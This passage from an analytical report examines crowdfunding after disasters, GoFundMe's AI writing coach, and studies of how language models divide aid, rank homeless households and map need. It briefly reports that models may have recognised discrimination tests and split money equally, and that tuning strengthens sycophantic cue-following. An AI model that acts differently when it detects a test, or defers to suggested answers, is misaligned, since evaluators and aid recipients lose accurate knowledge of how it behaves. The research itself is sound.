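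Gallagher explained that early cash is worth more than its face value because mortgage lenders hold the insurance money and release it as building costs come in. A family therefore often has to pay an architect before it can draw on its policy. Marshall Fire campaigns covered only 15 to 26 percent of the gap between insurance and rebuilding costs, but households that raised at least $30,000 started rebuilding four to eight months earlier than those that raised less. Some of that difference may be due to savings and good credit, since the households that raised the most also tended to be richer.

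Charities with fairer rules can be harder to use. The Community Foundation Boulder County set up a fund especially for people who needed the most help, but the money came with several conditions, as Bartosch reports in *New research by Philip Mulder studies the equity of crowdfunding support*. A family that raised $20,000 on GoFundMe was much better off than with nothing, even if its neighbours raised $25,000. And some donors who were helping a friend might have given nothing to a common fund.

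These points justify crowdfunding, but not as a substitute for public aid. Gallagher noted that richer households also find it easier to get federal disaster loans, because those depend on credit scores and existing debts. She and her colleagues had wondered whether private donations would offset this advantage, but the donations added to it.

### Software that writes the appeal

In March 2026 GoFundMe launched an AI assistant that it calls a smart fundraising coach, at first only in the United States. According to GoFundMe (2026), the assistant drafts titles and stories, suggests a goal and produces social media posts. It also recommends whom to share the campaign with and when to follow up, and sends reminders by text message and email.

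It presumably suggests the goal most likely to bring in money, which would make goals an even worse guide to what a household needs.

GoFundMe had already tied its campaigns more closely to social networks. The Associated Press article *GoFundMe bets social media can unlock Gen Z giving* describes a donation button for Instagram Stories, fundraising displays for livestreamers, and profiles where users can show the causes they support. By making giving more public, the profiles may increase the social pressure that seems to have favoured richer households in Colorado.

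GoFundMe said that campaigns using the coach raised more money early on, and it expected the coach to bring in an extra $125 million in the United States in 2026. That is about 5 percent of what the site raises in a year, at its stated rate of more than $50 million a week. People who choose to use a coach may already be keener fundraisers, and GoFundMe did not say how it had accounted for this, or whether the $125 million would be new giving or money diverted from other campaigns.

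An experiment gives better evidence on the writing itself. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, but readers were not told which. Each reader could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

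In the first study, with 658 readers, the human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2 percent of a reader's bonus, and the average human post 12.7 percent. In the second, with 642 readers, the human writers were ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize, and the averages were 13.3 percent for AI posts and 10.5 percent for human posts. The differences amounted to little money, but AI posts received more in both studies.

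The researchers also tested posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and mismatched posts tailored to someone quite different. Tailored posts raised more money than general ones in the second study but not in the first. Mismatched posts raised less than general ones in the first study and about the same in the second (11.0 against 11.1 percent of the bonus), but in both studies readers found the AI's mismatched posts clearly less persuasive than its general ones. A fundraiser with poor data about donors would do better to use a general appeal than to risk a mismatch.

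These were posts for charities, and the money came from the researchers. An appeal from a neighbour whose house has burned down may work differently, particularly if friends can tell that she didn't write it. Caffier and colleagues cite studies in which people valued advice and emotional support less once they learned that it came from AI.

### Whether the coach helps poor writers catch up

Good software could help the weakest writers most, and the experiment gives some support for this. Among readers who donated, the AI posts' share of the money exceeded the human posts' share by 5 percentage points when the human writers had academic training, and by 11 points when they were members of the public. The two studies had different readers and wide margins of error, so the contrast is only suggestive.

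But each reader had only ten cents to split among the charities. The experiment therefore shows that an AI-written appeal can raise more than a human-written one shown beside it, but not that people would give more in total if language models wrote every appeal. If they wouldn't, the advantage would disappear once use of the software became widespread, and anyone still writing without it would be worse off than before.

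The AI posts used longer words, more positive emotion and more moral language than the human ones, but they were not significantly more negative, so AI might not make appeals more harrowing. If GoFundMe's coach writes in the same way, appeals will become more polished and more alike. Strangers may then have to choose between campaigns by something else, such as the amount already raised, which depends heavily on the organiser's friends.

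A better text also does less for somebody with a small audience. Suppose one family can reach 1,000 people and another only 300, and every gift is $100. The first family's text is good and persuades 10 percent, raising $10,000, while the second's is weaker and persuades 6 percent, raising $1,800. The coach brings the second family's text up to the same standard, so it now raises $3,000. It also reminds the first family of 200 former colleagues, which increases that family's total to $12,000. The poorly connected family has gained more in proportion, but the gap between them has grown from $8,200 to $9,000.

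In Altadena, relatives created 49 percent of the campaigns and friends or other community members another 32 percent, so many people who write badly already have someone to write for them. The coach would be most useful to those who have nobody, but only if they know about it and can get online. Lukk and Schneiderhan found that many poor people never try crowdfunding because they can't or don't know how. To test whether the coach narrows the gap, GoFundMe could offer it to a random half of new organisers and compare the gains in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

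## Language models asked to divide aid

Language models can read appeals as well as write them. A charity with 10,000 applications and three caseworkers could ask a model to score each request, rank the applicants or split a budget. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a small program for making such choices, argues that at today's budgets nobody can set priorities on this scale by hand, and that these decisions are already increasingly being made by software. To find out how language models would decide, researchers have given them the kinds of choices that psychologists once gave to donors.

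### A hungry child against famine statistics

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) adapted the Rokia experiments for 16 language models from nine organisations. In each prompt (the text a model receives), Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some prompts then described one hungry child, such as Rokia, and others gave statistics on hunger in four African countries. The model had to choose a whole number of dollars. Over ten experiments, Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers.

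In the basic experiment, models gave the child $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79, a Cohen's d of 0.22. That is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley calculated from experiments on people, but the models' gifts also varied less. The models gave the child 27 cents more, while people gave roughly 20 cents more. It is hard to say how much more biased the models are, because nobody tested Raiyan's prompts on people and the later replications with human participants found almost no effect.

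The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Gift to the child | Gift to the statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
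| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The figures for individual models are uncertain. Kimi's is based on only 35 answers, whereas most of the others are based on 130. Some also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely answer, GPT-5.2 gave the child 40 cents more than the statistical victims. At 0.7, it gave the child a dollar less. GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from 40 cents less for the child to $2.20 more, so neither model consistently favoured one kind of victim.

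Temperature also affects the overall result. About three-quarters of the answers in the basic experiment came from the higher temperature, where the appendix reports a d of only 0.10, the same as Lee and Feeley's figure for people. The average gifts in the appendix are lower at both temperatures than the combined average in the main text. Raiyan weighted the models equally in the main analysis, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

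Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time, so they could not show a preference. Without them, the pooled d rises to 0.27. Llama 3 70B Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave the child the full $5 and might have given more with a higher limit, so the limit could also hide part of a real preference.

### Whether the gap is a mistake

Giving more to Rokia is an error only if the money would do more good elsewhere, and the prompts don't contain enough information to tell. The models are told that Rokia may starve and that any gift will go to her. The statistics give the number of people short of food, but not how many of them may die or what $5 would buy. For the same reason, GPT-5.2's preference for the statistical victims doesn't show that the model gave according to need.

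In one experiment, models gave over a dollar more to a single child in hospital, whose life was in danger, than to large groups that included many children who were poor or lacked healthcare but were not about to die. The single child's situation was plainly more severe, so part of that gap may be a reasonable response to need. The same experiment varied where the victims lived. An American child received $4.08 and a Malian child $3.80. Most of that difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the American child $4.53 and the Malian child $2.76.

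Raiyan also repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison between one sick child and eight. When the prompts described every child in detail, models gave $3.60 to the single child and $3.59 to the group, or about 45 cents for each of the eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect". But the prompts gave no treatment costs, and treating eight children presumably costs about eight times as much as treating one. The next dollar might therefore do equal good in either case, so equal gifts could be right.

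In another experiment, the average gift fell from $3.29 when there was one victim to $2.38 when there were three million. This looks like the severe form of compassion fade, but the decline may be partly because the single child had a name and an age, while the larger groups were anonymous. The number of victims explained only 6 percent of the variation in gifts.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. To apply this to aid, a researcher could give the model each group's risk of death, the cost of preventing a death and the aid already promised, so that one way of dividing the money would clearly save the most lives. The researcher could then change only the story and measure how many fewer lives the model's division would save.

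Another problem is that nine of the ten experiments had the model play a study participant and answer "as a person would". When Raiyan asked directly about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5 percent of the answers described it correctly, so a model that gives Rokia more may be imitating the textbook result. The assigned role can also change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave another player 49.1 percent of its money when told to be generous and 22.1 percent when told to be selfish. A charity would give its model a different role, perhaps that of a grant officer, which could widen or narrow the gap.

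### Where the preference comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In instruction tuning, developers train this base model further on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows requests and is pleasant to use. Raiyan suspects that instruction tuning strengthens the identifiable victim effect, because people may prefer sympathetic answers.

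The main evidence for an effect of instruction tuning is a comparison between two versions of Llama 3 70B. Cohen's d was 0.47 for the base model and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned model. But the base model gave the child $0.86 more than the statistical victims and the tuned model gave the child $0.99 more, so the gap in dollars barely grew. Cohen's d nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied much less, and the $5 limit was one reason for that. The limit could also have kept the tuned model from showing a larger preference, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of tuning, but it is much weaker evidence for one than the d values suggest.

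Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions differ in more than one stage of training. A comparison between the smaller Llama 3 8B models doesn't help, because the base version often failed to give a usable answer and the tuned version always gave $5.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a cleaner experiment on other biases. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned versions of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with different random starting points and measured 32 biases, including framing effects and stereotyping. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that instruction data was not the main source of bias.

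Two other studies attribute more of the bias to tuning. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, and traced this to the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never followed cues such as a suggested answer, and that tuning made the internal signal behind the tendency to follow them three to five times as strong.

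These findings are compatible if a model's biases come from pretraining and tuning determines how strongly they show. A tendency to favour Rokia could come from the human writing in the pretraining data and become more visible once developers train the model to sound caring. To test this, researchers would have to repeat Itzhak and colleagues' swap with the Rokia prompts.

### Reasoning and warnings

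Users often get better answers from a language model by telling it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Since arithmetic seemed to reduce people's gifts to Rokia, Raiyan expected reasoning to shrink the models' preference for her. The results depended on what the prompt told the model to think about:

| What the prompt told the model to think about | Gift to the child | Gift to the statistical victims | Cohen's d |
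|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the gift's impact and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the gap grew from 17 cents to 42, which is surprising because models were instructed to consider how many people they could help and the most effective use of the money. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, but has not checked the models' reasoning for this. The required answer format also put the donation before the explanation, so a model that followed it exactly might have named a sum before writing any reasoning.

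Telling models to think about lives saved per dollar removed the gap, mostly because gifts to the statistical victims rose by 40 cents. That is a better outcome than Small and colleagues got by teaching people about the bias, which closed most of the gap by reducing gifts to Rokia. Raiyan recommends that charities put similar instructions in their systems. However, the prompts included no costs or death rates, so the models could not work out where a dollar would save more lives. The instruction shifted money towards the larger group, which might be the wrong choice if the single child were cheaper to save.

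A more general appeal to do good was less effective. In another experiment, the prompts included a warning that people irrationally favour identifiable victims and an instruction to allocate money where it would do the most good. The model still favoured identifiable victims (d = 0.27).

Warning models about the bias made it worse. Raiyan used a paragraph much like the one Small and colleagues gave people. The models gave the child as much as before but gave the statistical victims 18 cents less, so the gap grew from $0.36 to $0.54. Raiyan says this closely matches the human result, but in people the warning narrowed the gap. The paper's summary table contradicts the experiment's results by listing a drop in the effect from 0.35 to 0.19. The 0.19 appears to be the fall in gifts to the statistical victims, copied into the wrong place.

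Raiyan also recommends showing a model competing cases together, on the grounds that this halves the effect, but the detailed results again suggest the opposite. When models saw only one appeal, they gave $2.94 to the child or $2.78 to the statistical victims. When they had to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept most of the rest. Rokia got about two-thirds of the donated money, a much more uneven split than when the appeals were shown separately. A charity dividing a fixed budget is in much the same position, so showing a model the cases together may not protect the charity from the effect.

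### Blame in requests for help

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), by a co-author of *GoFailMe*, came closer to holding need constant. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on nearly 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns, then turned these into 600 requests by adding names that suggested a person's sex and one of four racial groups.

In one appeal, a person without a working car has lost most of their shifts and is two months behind on the rent. Lukk wrote five versions of the appeal, all with the same opening and ending. The first doesn't explain what happened to the car. In the others, the person had an accident, put off having the engine checked, crashed while driving drunk, or crashed while driving drunk and has since started counselling.

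Fourteen models from seven companies did three tasks. They rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked small sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a set. The sets varied in size, so it helps to compare each gap with what an equal split would have given each person:

| Comparison | Average gap | Equal share | Gap as a percentage of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause against the person's own choice | $469 | $2,000 | 23% |
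| Own choice against a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 | $2,000 | 35% |
| Stigmatised cause, with against without steps to recover | $795 | $2,000 | 40% |
| White names against other names | $121 | $2,500 | 5% |
| Women's names against men's | $102 | $5,000 | 2% |

Blame therefore affected the amounts given far more than race or gender did. Grok 4.20 raised the third figure by giving $3,508 more to people who were trying to recover than to those who were not. The other 13 models averaged about $590. The race and gender gaps count differences in either direction, so a model that favoured women and one that favoured men would both add to the gender gap.

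Those last two figures come from sets of requests in which both the names and the stories differed. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average model's gap shrank to $36. The models may have identified the prompts as a test for discrimination, or training may have taught them to split money equally when a prompt looks like one. An equal split may also have been the right answer, since the requests were equal. But a charity would rarely receive requests that differ only in the applicant's name, so the larger gap is a better guide to what a working system might do.

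The direction of racial bias depended on the task. Models rated requests from people with Asian names slightly higher than those from people with white names when shown one request at a time, but ranked them slightly lower when shown several together. The effect of blame went in the same direction in all three tasks for nearly every model.

Lukk also tested prompts that told the models what to judge by. On a subset of the requests, the median gap in aid between requests attributed to outside causes and those attributed to personal choices was $165 with the original wording. The gap rose to $280 when the prompt asked who "would benefit most from receiving the funds", which Lukk calls the need wording, and to $381 when it asked who was "most deserving of support".

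The need wording is a question about marginal benefit. The gap Lukk measured was between people with blameless misfortunes and people who had made ordinary bad decisions, so it hardly fits the argument that rent money might do less lasting good for somebody who is still drinking and may soon lose another job. The person who had an accident and the one who neglected the engine both have no car and may soon have no home. Under the principle of impartiality, an aid agency should give them the same priority. The models seem to have treated "benefit most" partly as a question about who deserves help.

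Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the human pattern of blame most closely, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed it least, so larger models were not fairer in this respect. Lukk did not ask people to judge the same appeals, so the comparison with humans relies on earlier surveys about who deserves welfare. He also turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning and allowed them to answer only in numbers. Raiyan's results suggest that reasoning could make a large difference, but they don't show in which direction.

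### Ranking homeless households

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested models on questionnaires that 1,584 homeless or at-risk households in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024. The city's housing services use scores from such questionnaires to help decide who gets scarce places in housing programmes.

To protect the households' privacy, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from DeepSeek. The models compared households two at a time and chose which should get longer-term housing instead of an emergency shelter. A program combined these choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process.

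The two rankings from the same model had little in common. For families, the rank correlation between them was 0.13 with Llama and 0.28 with DeepSeek, and the highest for any group was 0.48. Each run used a different random sample of pairs, but households averaged more than 100 comparisons each, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A family's chance of a home would have depended heavily on which run the city used.

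The models' rankings also barely correlated with the official scores, with coefficients between −0.20 and 0.22. This counts less against the models, because the official scores have well-known faults. For families and young people, those scores were little better than chance at predicting whom caseworkers helped.

The researchers also tried eight other models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, on ten published pairs of households. When these models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to give the longer-term housing to the lower-risk household. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the higher-risk household. The prompt asked for a decision based on "household need" without defining it. If a charity does the same, its choice of model can determine which household gets the housing. The rules for American homelessness services prioritise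 households by severity, which would mean choosing the higher-risk household. Somebody who cares more about how many households stay housed might choose the lower-risk one.

In a follow-up study, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for a way to spot an unreliable ranking without knowing the right answer. They counted circles, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can agree with all three choices. For a long list of households, their measure of consistency is approximately:

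consistency = 1 − (4 × share of triples that form a circle)

A model whose choices never contradict each other scores 1. A model that chooses at random within each pair scores about 0, because a quarter of all triples are then circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A).

The team tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on emergency patients. Llama formed the fewest circles. Qwen formed the most in nearly every group, yet its rankings changed least from one run to the next. This can happen because a model that contradicts itself the same way every time produces a steady ranking. A charity that checked only whether Qwen's ranking was repeatable would miss the contradictions within it.

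The share of circles also stayed about the same as the lists grew longer. If the models had trouble only with households in similar situations, that share should have fallen, because most pairs in a long list are far apart. So the models seem to have contradicted themselves about clearly different households too. Larger models may do better, but consistency is not enough, because a model that always put blameless applicants first would get a perfect score on this measure.

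Small changes of wording can also alter a model's decisions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral dilemmas changed when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared how models and people distribute goods that cannot be split. They found that the models were sensitive to how the prompt presented the information, and they had difficulty bringing the models closer to human judgments by training them further on existing data.

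### Advice, summaries and decisions

None of these models decided who got real aid, and newer models may behave differently. But pressure to use language models for such decisions is growing. Pokharel and colleagues write that other social services have already adopted them, often without much scrutiny. They warn of "vibe prioritization", in which an overworked official asks a chatbot who should come first and accepts the answer.

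A more limited use is to have a model gather evidence for people to judge. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from reports on ReliefWeb, the UN's library of humanitarian documents, and attaches the supporting passages. Its developers warn against relying on the output alone for operational decisions. A model can only summarise existing reports, so a crisis that few agencies can reach will still look small.

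*AllotNet* proposes using software to apply human judgment. The researchers want to learn a readable rule from the choices of people in many cultures, so that it doesn't reflect only the preferences of whoever wrote the code. So far they have tested the method on an artificial population whose preferences they set in advance. This test can show whether the software recovers a known rule, but real people may disagree about whom to help, and someone would still have to decide whose judgment counts.

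Advice from a model may have little influence on private donors. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who discussed a donation with a language model gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant.

But predictions can sway people who are choosing between applicants. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 458 people chose between homeless households. Seeing a computer's predictions pushed undecided participants towards the household less likely to become homeless again. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee that they will decide by their own idea of need.

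## Maps of need built from messages and satellite images

Nobody can rank requests for help until the requests arrive with some indication of where they came from. When Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area in August 2017, calls overloaded the 911 system and many residents asked for rescue on social media instead, according to Zou, Lam and colleagues in *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*. Software can collect such posts and map where people seem to need help, but the map leaves out people who don't post. Other software uses satellite images to map damaged buildings, so it misses any harm that isn't visible from above.

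### How posts become a map

To make a map from posts, software collects them, identifies what each one reports and where, and ranks areas or problems by the results. *DisImpact* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) did this for three hurricanes that struck the United States in autumn 2024, searching TikTok, Reddit and YouTube for the storms' names and similar keywords. The TikTok search returned 67,027 videos. A language model that can also interpret pictures and video discarded 29 percent of these as irrelevant, since "hurricane" also appears in posts about the Miami Hurricanes football team and in the hashtags of unrelated adverts. A model then sorted the remaining posts into categories such as casualties, damaged infrastructure and requests for food, water or shelter.

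They left out X (formerly Twitter) because it ended free access for academics in 2023. Most earlier hurricane research used Twitter, so its results are based on a source that few researchers can now afford.

Finding out where a post comes from is harder. Most posts have no precise coordinates, as *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) points out. Of the 385,213 tweets about Harvey that Zou and colleagues kept, only 1.5 percent had them. For most of the others they could place, they used the address in the user's profile, so someone who had fled to Dallas could still be counted as being in Houston. They could not place 42 percent of the tweets. A post may also name several places, such as a town where a bridge has collapsed and another where a shelter has opened. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) describes using language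 models to separate the places a disaster hit from those a post merely mentions.

For the ranking, Yao and colleagues calculated a weekly index that combines how common each category is with how strongly the public reacted to posts that week. Including reactions brings back the problem with engagement-based feeds, because a few viral videos could raise the index in a week with no new damage. Still, the index rose and fell with federal disaster aid and, for the California wildfires of 2025, with satellite detections of fire, sometimes with a delay. This supports using the index to follow a disaster from week to week, but it does not test whether the index can identify the worst-hit neighbourhood.

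### What Harvey's tweets revealed

There is good evidence that social media posts can reveal damage. Zou and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Hurricane Sandy by Kryvasheyeu and others, which compared 50 American metropolitan areas and found that those with more tweets per person also had more economic damage per person. Posts can also reveal damage that officials have missed. FEMA's initial computer-modeled estimates after Hurricane Harvey missed 46 percent of the property damage that people had tweeted about during the storm, according to Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018). Posts also arrive quickly enough that, after the 2019 earthquakes in Ridgecrest, California, a damage map made from tweets had largely stabilized within 12 to 14 hours, according to *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens*.

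Zou and colleagues compared 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana to see whether people in equally damaged places tweeted equally about Hurricane Harvey. For each county, they divided the number of tweets about the hurricane by the number of tweets on all subjects. This adjusts for differences in Twitter use, so a poor county would not score low merely because few residents had accounts.

While the storm was over the region, counties with more rain had higher scores. But at the same rainfall, scores were lower in counties with more mobile homes, more households headed by women and more homes without a telephone. A county with one standard deviation more mobile homes needed about 0.6 standard deviations more rain to reach the same score. Rainfall is not the same as damage, but mobile homes tend to be fragile, so the counties where people tweeted less were probably not safer.

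The study may understate the problem because it left out counties with fewer than 50 tweets in its sample of general traffic. The sample contained only about one tweet in a thousand, so a county could have produced tens of thousands of tweets in four weeks and still been excluded. Many of the missing counties were presumably rural.

Samuels and Taylor (2019), in *Applied Methodology for Identifying Hurricane-Induced Social Media Signal Changes in Vulnerable Populations*, looked for the same pattern within Houston. They divided the city into hexagons and kept those where FEMA had rated at least one building as destroyed, so that every area had serious damage. Then they compared each area's daily tweet count with its usual count. Counts tended to be lower relative to normal in areas with more people who were elderly, disabled or without a car. The strongest correlations, of about −0.28, appeared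 three to five days after the heaviest rain.

That relationship is weak, and some of it may be due to chance, because Samuels and Taylor tested 14 characteristics at six hexagon sizes and presented the size that showed the clearest pattern. People may also have stopped tweeting from an area because they had left it. The researchers think this is unlikely, because leaving is hardest for people who are disabled or have no car, and evacuation notices came late and covered only a few counties. Dead batteries and power cuts seem more plausible explanations, particularly for poorer people who normally rely on free Wi-Fi in cafes or at work.

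Badly hit areas may send few messages. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, half of the deaths in New York occurred in an area with little or no Twitter activity, according to a study by Shelton and others that Samuels and Taylor cite. They also mention an earlier study of Hurricane Harvey, which found that damage was as closely related to a fall in tweeting in some areas as to a rise in others. A crisis map could therefore flag a district that suddenly goes quiet instead of marking it as safe.

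These results are consistent with Kryvasheyeu's. A hurricane devastates some cities and barely touches others, so a comparison of cities mostly reflects the path of the storm. Neighbourhoods in the same city may have similar damage but very different access to electricity, phones and the internet. Someone deciding where to send a rescue boat usually has to choose between neighbourhoods. More people have since joined social networks, but *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026) still describes marginalised and poorly connected people as systematically under-represented in online discussion of disasters.

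### Two districts with equal damage

Suppose a storm leaves 100 fallen trees across the roads in each of two districts. People report 80 percent of the trees in the first district and 20 percent in the second. A map built from these reports shows 80 fallen trees in the first district and 20 in the second, although the damage is equal. If the city divides its crews in proportion to the map, the first district gets four times as many crews as the second. At these reporting rates, the second district would need 400 fallen trees to look as badly hit as the first.

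The distortion is worse if the map counts messages instead of trees, because people in the first district are also more likely to report a tree that somebody else has already reported. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the 80 trees would produce about 161 messages and the 20 trees about 22, a ratio of more than seven to one.

A city can't tell from a map of reports whether a district with few reports has few fallen trees or has residents who haven't reported them. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) gives an example from a flood in New York. About four hours into the storm, residents had reported flooded streets in only 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts, which are small areas used for statistics. The other 92 percent had no reports, but residents reported floods in 346 tracts in the period that followed.

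### Learning from repeat reports

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to use reports alone to distinguish areas with few problems from areas where people report few of them. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that it is there, and any later reports of the same tree show how readily people in that area report things. If fallen trees in a district get hardly any repeat reports, there are probably many more that nobody has reported, whereas if they get many, the city has probably heard about most of the fallen trees there.

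The method counts the repeat reports and divides them by the time during which people could have made them:

reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time between each first report and the inspection or repair

The average delay before somebody reports a new problem is 1 divided by this rate. The same model gives the share of problems that anybody reports before they go away:

share reported = 1 − e^(−reporting rate × days the problem lasts)

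Here e is a constant, about 2.718. In the two invented districts, the calculation goes as follows, using the average figures that the model predicts:

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Trees that somebody reports | 80 | 20 |
| Repeat reports | 81 | 2.3 |
| Days from first report to clearance, all trees together | 151 | 31 |
| Reporting rate per day | 0.54 | 0.074 |
| Share of trees reported within three days | 80% | 20% |
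| Estimated number of fallen trees | 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 | 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 |

The correction recovers the true number in both districts without an inspection. But it is much less reliable in the second district, which needs it most, because the estimate there depends on two or three repeat reports. With the same 31 days of observation, three repeat reports would give an estimate of 79 trees, and one would give 217.

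With enough data, the estimates become much steadier. Liu and colleagues used 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition came after an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, which is harder to notice, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported the same kind of problem three times as fast as others.

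In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, though each association was modest. For instance, an area with one standard deviation more white residents than average had a reporting rate about 6 percent higher. Chicago's neighbourhoods also differed widely in how fast they reported, but some social characteristics had a different relationship with reporting there. Another city therefore can't correct its map by applying New York's figures to its own poor districts.

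Faster reporting doesn't guarantee faster help. Residents of the Bronx reported tree problems quickly, but the city was slow to resolve them. The city dealt with the most dangerous problems within 2 days of their occurring in Manhattan but took up to 14 days in Queens, and part of that gap arose after the problems were reported. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parks department rank problems by when they probably began instead of when they were first reported, and send inspectors to areas where residents report slowly. The department was considering both.

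### When the correction fails

The method requires people to report the same incident independently. This is plausible for a fallen tree on a public street, but not for food poisoning or bedbugs, where the people affected talk to one another or only one household knows. It is also implausible for a hungry family or a diabetic without insulin. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could work for 911 calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. This would include a crash on a main road but not a heart attack at home.

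Social media posts are also a poor fit because thousands of people may repost one video of a flooded street, and counting those reposts as independent reports would overstate how readily people in the district report incidents. The city or charity also has to record repeat reports and link them to the same incident, but many systems delete duplicates to save work.

Disasters also make the method harder to use, because it assumes that people report at a steady rate. The researchers checked their estimates using storms, for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. But if a hurricane cuts off a district's electricity and phones, its reporting rate from an ordinary month no longer applies. If the district sends no messages, there are no repeat reports either, so the method has no data from which to make an estimate.

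Other corrections use information from outside the silent district. The New York flood study assumes that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together, and it allows for differences in how likely tracts are to report. A silent tract surrounded by flooded ones may then get a high estimated risk, especially if its residents seldom report floods. Another approach combines residents' reports with official inspections, which are far fewer but do not depend on who complains. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes such a model, which used 9.6 million reports and a million inspection ratings from New York. The results showed that richer neighbourhoods reported problems at higher rates.

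Builders of new software can easily postpone correcting for differences in reporting. *Scaling the Queue*, for example, proposes an AI system for sorting New York's complaints and recommends making this correction first, but lists it as a priority for later work.

### Damage seen from above

Satellites can photograph districts where people send few messages as easily as those where they send many. UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, has traditionally had experts interpret the images by comparing each building before and after a disaster. In *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*, Bromley, Jauer and Matias report a test of SKAI, the Google tool that GiveDirectly consulted in Jamaica, on nine emergencies that included floods in Bangladesh and a volcanic eruption in Tonga.

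In the test, one model outlined the buildings and another produced a rough map of where damage seemed worst. As with Microsoft's HASTE, analysts then labelled a sample of buildings to train the model and checked its results for the rest. On average, they could cover an area seven times as large and produce initial findings in a sixth of the time, or less than a day. That doesn't include the wait for clear images, which can last several days.

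SKAI reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more, where 1 is perfect, when it had a large sample with enough damaged buildings. The test compared its results with UNOSAT's manual assessments, which also rely on satellite images, so it measured agreement with experts rather than accuracy about conditions on the ground. The best models needed at least 500 examples each of damaged and undamaged buildings. A village of 300 houses could not supply that many, so the method may work less well in small or thinly populated places.

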